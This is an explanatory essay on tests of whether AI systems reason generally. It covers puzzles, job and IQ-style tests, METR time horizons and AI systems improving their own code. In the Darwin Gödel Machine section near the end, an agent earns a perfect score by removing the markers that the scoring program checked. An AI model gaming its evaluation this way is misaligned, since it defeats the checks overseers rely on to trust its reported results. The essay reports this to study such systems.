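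Another objection invalidated part of the study. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a boat has to carry pairs of people across under certain restrictions, had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple team marked models as wrong for failing to do it. A Spanish group repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using only solvable crossings, and models handled cases with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so output limits didn't fully explain the failures.

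Later in 2025, researchers at Cognizant used a small language model to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making more than a million moves without an error. They supplied the strategy, split the work into single moves, and had copies of the model vote on each one. The result shows that a suitable harness can keep errors from accumulating, which addresses the Apple team's claim about following procedures. It isn't evidence of general reasoning, because the model didn't have to find the strategy itself.

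A disguised puzzle keeps the same length and structure but changes the words. Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, involves stacking blocks into a given arrangement. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues replaced its actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" but kept the rules logically identical. In their 2024 tests, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The ordinary models had evidently relied on having read about stacking blocks. o1-preview relied on this much less, but its score still fell by nearly half when the words changed.

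People show large drops like these too, though sceptics take the drops in models to show that the models match patterns. In a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, only about one person in ten picks the right cards to check an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but around three-quarters succeed when the rule is about who may drink beer. Few people conclude from this that most people can't reason. A collapse to almost nothing, as with the ordinary models of 2024, does count against a system, but newer models don't collapse in that way. In a 2025 comparison by Augusto Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a specialised planning program. Disguising the problems lowered its score, though by less than earlier studies had found for older models.

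## Would matching people at jobs or mental tests settle it?

Grid games and disguised puzzles have fixed rules and a definite end, but many problems in ordinary life have neither. Some proposed tests therefore use a whole task from ordinary life, such as completing a university course or doing a job. Others use the mental tests psychologists developed for people.

### Coffee and a degree

In 2007 Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this into the coffee test in 2012, according to *What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To pass, a robot has to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, figure out its buttons, find the coffee in the cabinet and make a cup.

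A robot that passed the coffee test could evidently see, handle objects and cope with a layout that nobody had described to it. But kitchens are much alike, and a developer could train a robot on thousands of them. MIRI makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A car that drove itself through traffic might well have looked like AGI to a researcher in the 1960s, but Google managed it partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand, which nobody would count as general intelligence. Failing the test shows even less about reasoning, since a person who can't move their arms would fail too.

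Two results from 2025 each covered half of the test. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used its π0.5 model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. A later model from the same company made espresso drinks for 13 hours, but on a machine it had been trained on. To pass, a robot would have to make coffee in many unfamiliar homes.

Goertzel's robot student test, also from 2012, asks for a robot that can enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans", and get its degree. This covers far more than making coffee, because a student must learn new material for several years and often do laboratory work and group projects. Exams are the easy part for a language model. In *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), Beatriz Borges and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and it answered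 about 66% correctly. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would surely do better.

A system could earn much of a physics degree without learning anything during the course, because its training data contain many physics textbooks and worked answers to similar exams. A better test would use a course on material written after the system's training ended. The course could also be online, since a subject like history can be studied without a robot body.

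### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then relaxed this to require only the potential to automate those jobs, because many current jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. He argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each one.

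MIRI suggests making the test concrete with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American lorry driver's licence. MIRI admits that this is somewhat unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. But many unusually able people could pass nearly any of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a machine that learned quickly and forgot nothing wouldn't need that long.

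If one system learned most jobs from ordinary instruction, that would be very strong evidence of general reasoning. Failure would be weak evidence against it, because many jobs also require hands, a licence or a customer's trust. People still do most paid work, so no system has passed in the strict sense. Judging whether any system could pass requires measuring what systems can do when given real work.

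### Making a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a money-making test in 2023. The tester tells a system to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The system would have to research what sells, find a manufacturer, negotiate and advertise, with people stepping in only for things like legal approvals. Suleyman said a pass would show "artificial capable intelligence", a stage on the way to AGI.

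A single pass would be hard to interpret because of luck. Consider a program that only places fair bets until it has either turned its $100,000 into $1 million or lost everything. Fair bets leave the average outcome at $100,000, so the program must reach $1 million one time in ten:

$$p \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p) \times \$0 = \$100{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.1$$

A reckless shopkeeper who spends everything on one fashionable product is acting much like a gambler in a casino. If 100 developers tried the test and announced only their successes, gambling alone could produce about ten such announcements. Repeated success by the same system would be much better evidence, though more of commercial skill than of any broader ability.

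Real trials have been far more modest. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. With newer models, better software and a second agent supervising the first, the shop later made a profit in most weeks, but this was still far from a tenfold return.

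### Ng's Turing-AGI test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng designed his test to match what the public expects of AGI. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), the test subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with continuing feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

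This test has two advantages over those above. The judge doesn't reveal the job beforehand, so developers can't tune a system to it. Ng thinks they do this, at least indirectly, with published benchmarks. The training period also checks whether the system can learn a job, while most tests check only whether it can already do one.

The test's weakness is that Ng doesn't specify how many judges or jobs a system must face. A system that could learn 70% of the jobs that judges might choose would pass a single trial 70% of the time, but would pass ten independent trials in a row only 2.8% of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$). A pass on one job is therefore modest evidence of generality, while passes on ten varied jobs would be excellent evidence. Ng suggested a competition and said it would be good if every system fell short, because that would deflate the hype about AGI.

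### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks. As set out by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, AI systems must be able to:

1. follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters;
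2. do the same for new novels, including what the text only implies;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or from talking with a non-expert;
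7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition;
9. make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, on the same condition;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges decides, and it can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, as long as doing it would take only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Using a completely separate system for each task would not count. The loser gives money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus, so for the bet to make financial sense Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI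 had become general.

They are probably right about that, but the bar is much higher than general reasoning requires. A system can miss only two tasks, so it must do at least one of the three that call for a great book, screenplay or discovery. Several readers of Marcus and Brundage's announcement complained that almost no human could do these things. Failing to complete eight tasks would therefore be weak evidence that a system cannot reason.

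Another reader noticed that the bet mostly doesn't require a system to succeed repeatedly. A system that avoided inventing cases in only 30% of its legal briefs would still have a 97% chance of producing at least one clean brief in ten attempts. The mathematical task is stricter, because a later clarification requires success on all 20 papers. A system that got each paper right 90% of the time would have only a 12% chance of passing. The judges should require repeated success on every task, though less of it than the mathematical task requires.

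*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In late 2026 the bet is still open. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games make the video-game task look much closer. OpenAI's manuscripts with Lean proofs do the same for the mathematical task, although writing its own formal proofs doesn't necessarily show that a system can translate other people's. The scientific claims of September 2026 are still in dispute. The prizes for books and screenplays depend on taste, so the judges may find those tasks the hardest to settle.

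### How long a task can a system finish?

These proposals mostly give a yes or a no. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how much work a system can do before it fails. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the successes and failures, which has this form:

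$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If $t = h$, the probability of success is one half, so a system with a 16-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish two days' work. With $k = 1$, that system would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The 16 hours is how long a person would take, and the system may finish much sooner.

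| System | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. All of them predate GPT-6 Astra.

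METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten that take 16 hours each. On the curve with $k = 1$, a system with a 32-hour horizon would complete 6.7 of them on average, and one with a 64-hour horizon would complete 8. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the results can't distinguish the two systems, even though one horizon is double the other. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, and paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

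Long tasks are better evidence of reasoning than short ones, because a system has to notice its mistakes and change its plans. But METR's tasks are fairly self-contained and have clear measures of success. In a 2025 comparison, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer by looking at the screen. A figure such as "a 12-hour horizon" should therefore be given with the kind of work it applies to.

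### Paid work

Results on professional work are similarly uneven. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compared the AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5's work at least as good about 39% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

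Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took 240 complete projects from freelancers for their *Remote Labor Index* (2025), including architecture, animation and game design. They asked whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on each project. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 on fewer than 2%.

The same model matched professionals on more than a third of one set of real tasks and almost none of another. *GDPval* supplies a clear brief and the relevant files, and usually requires a document. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often required video or three-dimensional models. Agents submitted damaged or incomplete files. Newer systems have since appeared, so neither 2.5% nor 70.9% is a good estimate of what the best system can do now, but the gap between the two benchmarks still shows how much the choice of work affects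 the answer.

### Does useful work show general reasoning?

Hendrycks and colleagues refuse to define AGI by economic value. The iPhone has generated billions of dollars, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered an economic definition, under which a system would count as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

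The iPhone example rules out profit as a test of general reasoning, but it doesn't rule out jobs. A phone earns its money by doing a few things for a great many people, whereas Nilsson's test requires a system to do thousands of different things. A defender of the test can say that this is what generality means. If the same system can work as a paralegal, a bookkeeper and a travel agent, it seems perverse to ask whether it has some further quality called general reasoning.

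That defence is nearly right, except that a bundle of narrow programs, which MIRI calls a "Kludge AI", could behave in the same way. Suppose an economy has 1,000 jobs and a company builds a separate program for each, trained for years on that job alone. The bundle can do every job, so it has the same economic output as a system that reasons generally until a new kind of job appears. The general system could learn that job from a manager and a manual, but the bundle can't do it until engineers build another program.

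A language model trained on examples from every common profession lies somewhere between the two. Evaluators can find out where by giving it jobs that were rare or nonexistent when its training ended and measuring how much instruction it needs compared with a new employee. Ng's test comes closest to this. Total revenue and the number of jobs automated are much weaker evidence, because both can rise when developers train models on more jobs.

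### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

A tester can try to measure the abilities that jobs depend on instead of sampling the jobs themselves. The most widely used list of these abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Psychologists gave many people many different tests and calculated how strongly each pair of scores was correlated. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a smaller number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations. For example, if people who remember lists of digits well usually also remember lists of words well, one memory ability may explain both.

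The model has three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. These group into broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and retrieving stored knowledge. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which reflects how people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten equally weighted abilities on the middle level. They divided each ability's points among narrower skills, which they checked using adapted versions of human tests. The scores below are out of 10.

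| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but could not remember a grocery list from the day before. It lost marks for retrieval because it often made things up, and for speed because it was slow with images and sound.

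In on-the-spot reasoning, the most relevant category here, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people know. It got half marks for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples, and no marks for adaptation. The adaptation test, based on a card-sorting task, requires working out an unstated rule only from being told "right" or "wrong". It is arguably the part of the battery closest to general reasoning, yet it is worth 1% of the total. Astra's success at games with unstated rules suggests that a current system would do much better on it.

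Vision and hearing make up 20% of the total, so a system that could only read and write would score at most 80%, however well it reasoned. Hendrycks and colleagues published their tasks so that anyone could score newer systems, but the totals of 27% and 57% are for models from 2023 and 2025 and don't show how Astra would score.

### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

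$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90\%$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0\%$$

An arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, while a geometric mean falls to zero if any ability scores zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

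Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a stricter score. He calculates a family of averages, from the lenient arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which is harsher than the geometric mean, and then averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The stricter numbers also have problems. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with one millionth to avoid this. Had he used one billionth, the result would have been about 8%, and neither replacement value is based on anything measured about GPT-5. He also simulates raising the memory storage score from zero to 30%. This adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%, and it is hard to believe that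 gaining a mediocre memory would more than triple a system's intelligence.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% on the same puzzles a few months later.

Whether a zero on one ability should disqualify a system depends on the claim being made. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. He could follow an argument and solve problems, but he could not live on his own. A zero for memory is therefore compatible with general reasoning, though it rules out anything like full human ability. To judge reasoning, it is best to look at the reasoning scores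 and ignore both averages.

Developers can also use a system's strengths to cover its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a system with no lasting memory can reread a huge record of past conversations each time, and how one that misremembers facts can search the web. They call these workarounds "contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. That seems harsh when a workaround succeeds, since people also keep diaries to help them remember. Their stronger point is that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable when a task lasts for weeks.

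### Which people should a system match?

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades systems separately on performance and generality instead of giving a single total. Level 0 means no AI. An "emerging" system at level 1 is at least as good as an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the levels and lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow systems at level 4, which no general system had reached.

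In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at level 1 for generality. They did not fix a list of tasks, so the level of a current system is a matter of judgement. That judgement is especially difficult for a system with uneven abilities, which may be at level 4 in mathematics and level 1 in remembering what its user told it last week.

DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, is meant to remove the guesswork. Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of the people the system beat on each of ten faculties. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the percentiles in *Levels of AGI* refer to skilled adults. The choice of group makes a large difference, because someone who beats half of all adults at drafting a contract may be worse than nearly every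 lawyer.

The framework has produced no scores for real systems yet, and its published profiles are invented examples. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of learning, attention, social understanding and a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

One of their example profiles beats the human median on all ten faculties, which is much harder than matching an average person. If the ten abilities were independent, only $0.5^{10}$, or about one person in 1,000, would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fail. People have uneven profiles too, though less extreme ones than machines, so requiring a machine to have no weak spots holds it to a higher standard than nearly everyone who can reason.

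### Tests made for people

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe gave IQ tests to a simple program with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It recognised a few common types of question, such as "what comes next in 7, 10, 13, 16?", and guessed at the others. It scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests, although it could do nothing except answer IQ test questions.

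An IQ test works on people because human abilities correlate. Someone who is good at continuing number series is usually also good at many things the test leaves out, so a short test can indicate a much wider range of ability. The program had no such wider range, so its score showed how many questions it had answered correctly but was not evidence of intelligence. The same could be true of a language model's score on any test that psychologists have validated only on people.

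One reply is that language models' abilities also correlate with one another. Curmudgeon's Corner, a pseudonymous writer in Aporia Magazine, describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who compared 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor explained much of the pattern, as it does in people.

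But this factor may reflect how developers build models. A company that spends more on training usually gives its model more text on every subject, so all the scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac were unsure whether they had found general intelligence or only general achievement. They thought the evidence might favour achievement, because intelligence tests need problems that are new to the person taking them. To separate the two, researchers could compare models that had the same amount of training and check whether their abilities were still correlated.

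A stronger reply is that testers can stop relying on the correlations. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory, vision and reasoning separately, so a high score in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory. Such tests would have exposed the limits of Sanghi and Dowe's program. But a similar problem remains within each ability, because a handful of induction puzzles still has to represent induction as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword the questions and to use similar but distinct ones.

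In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman had proposed a tougher remedy, in which intelligence researchers would write a unique IQ test battery for each computer. At the harder of his two levels, programmers would have to supply all the algorithms before the computer received any data, and the computer would have to organise the information itself. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 that such a battery might only work as an elaborate CAPTCHA, made up of tasks that machines happened to be bad at that year. Detterman's approach would still clearly improve on published IQ tests, as long as the testers chose problems for their novelty and not because current machines failed them.

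## Does writing its own code show that a system reasons?

Among the jobs proposed as tests of general reasoning, AI development is unusual because it produces more capable AI systems. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which does the same in turn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people have cited it as a key indicator of AGI.

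### From Good to the Gödel machine

The idea of machines designing better machines goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes Good's 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

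I. J. Good argued that a machine with general ability would be skilled at designing machines. People who treat self-improvement as a test infer general ability from that skill, so they must also assume that designing minds draws on every other ability. An AI researcher needs mathematics, programming and experimental design, and has to judge which of many ideas deserves an expensive trial. Researchers also need to be able to tell whether a new system is better at law, medicine or conversation. On this view, a machine that lacked even one important ability would eventually get stuck, so a machine that kept improving itself would have to be general.

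The premise is plausible but too strong. Few AI researchers know much law, but they can measure a model's progress in it with a benchmark that lawyers wrote. Natural selection is also a counterexample to the idea that only a reasoner can produce a reasoner. It produced people through variation and survival, without reasoning, though it took almost four billion years.

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", described a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite its own design, using each improvement to make the next. It could start well below human intelligence. If that is possible, a system's first improvements to itself would not show that it reasons generally, because general reasoning might only appear much later.

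Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a mathematical form in 2003 with the Gödel machine. This is a program that contains a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal, expressed as a quantity called utility. While it works, part of it searches for a proof about some change to its own code. It makes the change only when it has proved that

$$E[\text{utility} \mid \text{make the change now}] > E[\text{utility} \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

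Here $E$ is the expected value. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so the machine might miss a useful change because it can't prove that the change is useful. The practical difficulty is worse, because nobody can prove in advance that even an obvious improvement will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, for example, can confuse some models.

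### Four meanings of "writes its own code"

People who say a system writes its own code can mean four different things. The table pairs each with a process that does it, or comes closest to doing it, without general reasoning.

| What the system does | The nearest process without general reasoning |
|---|---|
| Writes programs | A line of code that prints itself |
| Writes the software that trains and runs it | A compiler that compiles its own source code |
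| Changes its own harness or weights | AlphaGo Zero, which improved at Go by playing itself |
| Designs a successor without people | Natural selection, though no program has done it |

The weakest meaning is trivial if all that matters is that the code is the system's own. This line of Python prints an exact copy of itself:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

A one-line program can print its own code by storing a template of the line and printing the template with a copy of the template inserted into it. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Writing a program to solve a problem that someone has just described is much harder, and can be good evidence of reasoning. But the evidence comes from the problem being new, and it would be just as good if the program had nothing to do with AI.

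Compilers show that improving one's own software can be mechanical too. A compiler translates human-written source code into instructions a computer can run. When engineers build GCC, a widely used compiler, they first translate its source code with whatever compiler they already have, and the result may run slowly. They then use this slow GCC to translate the same source code again, which can produce a faster GCC. If the faster GCC translates the source code once more, it produces an identical copy of itself. It can't improve further because every idea in it came from the people who wrote the source code.

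DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved by changing its weights, the connection strengths in its neural network. In 2017 it started with random moves and played against itself, adjusting the weights after each batch of games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The improvement was limited to Go, where the rules determine automatically who has won.

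### How AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that has written part of the software behind its own language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares its method to natural selection. It works in five steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores attempts.
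2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best correct programs, along with enough variety to avoid a dead end, and returns to step 2.

Google used this loop on code that multiplies large grids of numbers during the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The new code was 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Another program that AlphaEvolve wrote, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

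These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but they are far from an explosion. If a 23% speed-up of one piece of code cuts total training time by 1%, that piece must have taken up about 5% of the total. Eliminating it entirely would shorten training by only about 5%. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time, and the easiest savings usually come first.

People also did much of the thinking. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer sets up the system with expert guidance before the search begins. The mathematicians and other experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The language model's suggestions must be good, since random edits to a program hardly ever help. But once someone has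 chosen the code to improve and written a program that measures success, a narrow search can find the improvements.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

Zhang and colleagues built a system that edits its own harness, which people in this field often call a scaffold. They replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with trials. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, powered by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

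1. The machine picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, though any agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark problems, and more if it does well.
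5. The machine adds the agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the machine discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the original agent. SWE-bench gives an agent a real software project and a bug report, then runs tests to check the agent's fix. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, but 30.7% is the fairer figure because choosing the best of many agents on so few problems favours lucky ones.

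The agent's improvements were sensible, but similar to features that human engineers had already given coding agents. It learned to view part of a file rather than the whole file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues ran the same harness with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original harness. The best agent from the SWE-bench search also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never tried. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with a rise from 20% to 24.5% that could be chance.

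Two comparisons help to show what the loop contributed. In one, the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them, and progress slowed early. In the other, the machine kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change held back everything after it. Both self-improvement and the archive therefore helped. But people designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the machine could not alter these or the language model. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's abilities limit the whole system.

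Other systems have fewer restrictions of this kind. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent* can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, included in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This addresses the original design's questionable assumption that the agent with the best coding score will also be the best at improving agents.

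The scoring program remains a weak point. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score without fixing this fault. It had removed the markers that the scoring program looked for, so a person needed to check the program.

Language models can also help to change a model's weights. Anthropic has long trained Claude partly on Claude's own criticisms of its answers, and some people have argued that this already makes Claude a seed AI. The objection is that people choose the principles behind the criticisms, run the training and decide whether the result is better.

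### AI-written code and AI-led research

Language models at AI companies now do much more of the work than they did in these experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's own software in May. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

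Both figures come from Anthropic, and they measure the quantity of code. If total output rose eightfold and people wrote 20% of it, they would still be writing 1.6 times as much as before, so Claude's code would mostly add to theirs rather than replace it. The extra code can be valuable or just long-winded. The 80% figure also doesn't show who decided what the code should do, a decision that may take more reasoning than writing it. Anthropic lists research taste, the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, among the things that remain hardest for AI.

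A later figure from Anthropic is more relevant to the question. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means level AL4 on Anthropic's scale, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model may be a poor judge of who had the important idea, and outsiders can't repeat the ratings because the work is confidential.

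The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

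METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, AI assistance contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

This is much less than employees estimated in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who can write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

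The factor of two is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

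Even if the figure is exactly right, it shows that AI is a very useful research tool, not that it reasons generally. Faster computer chips have also sped up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use the models as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

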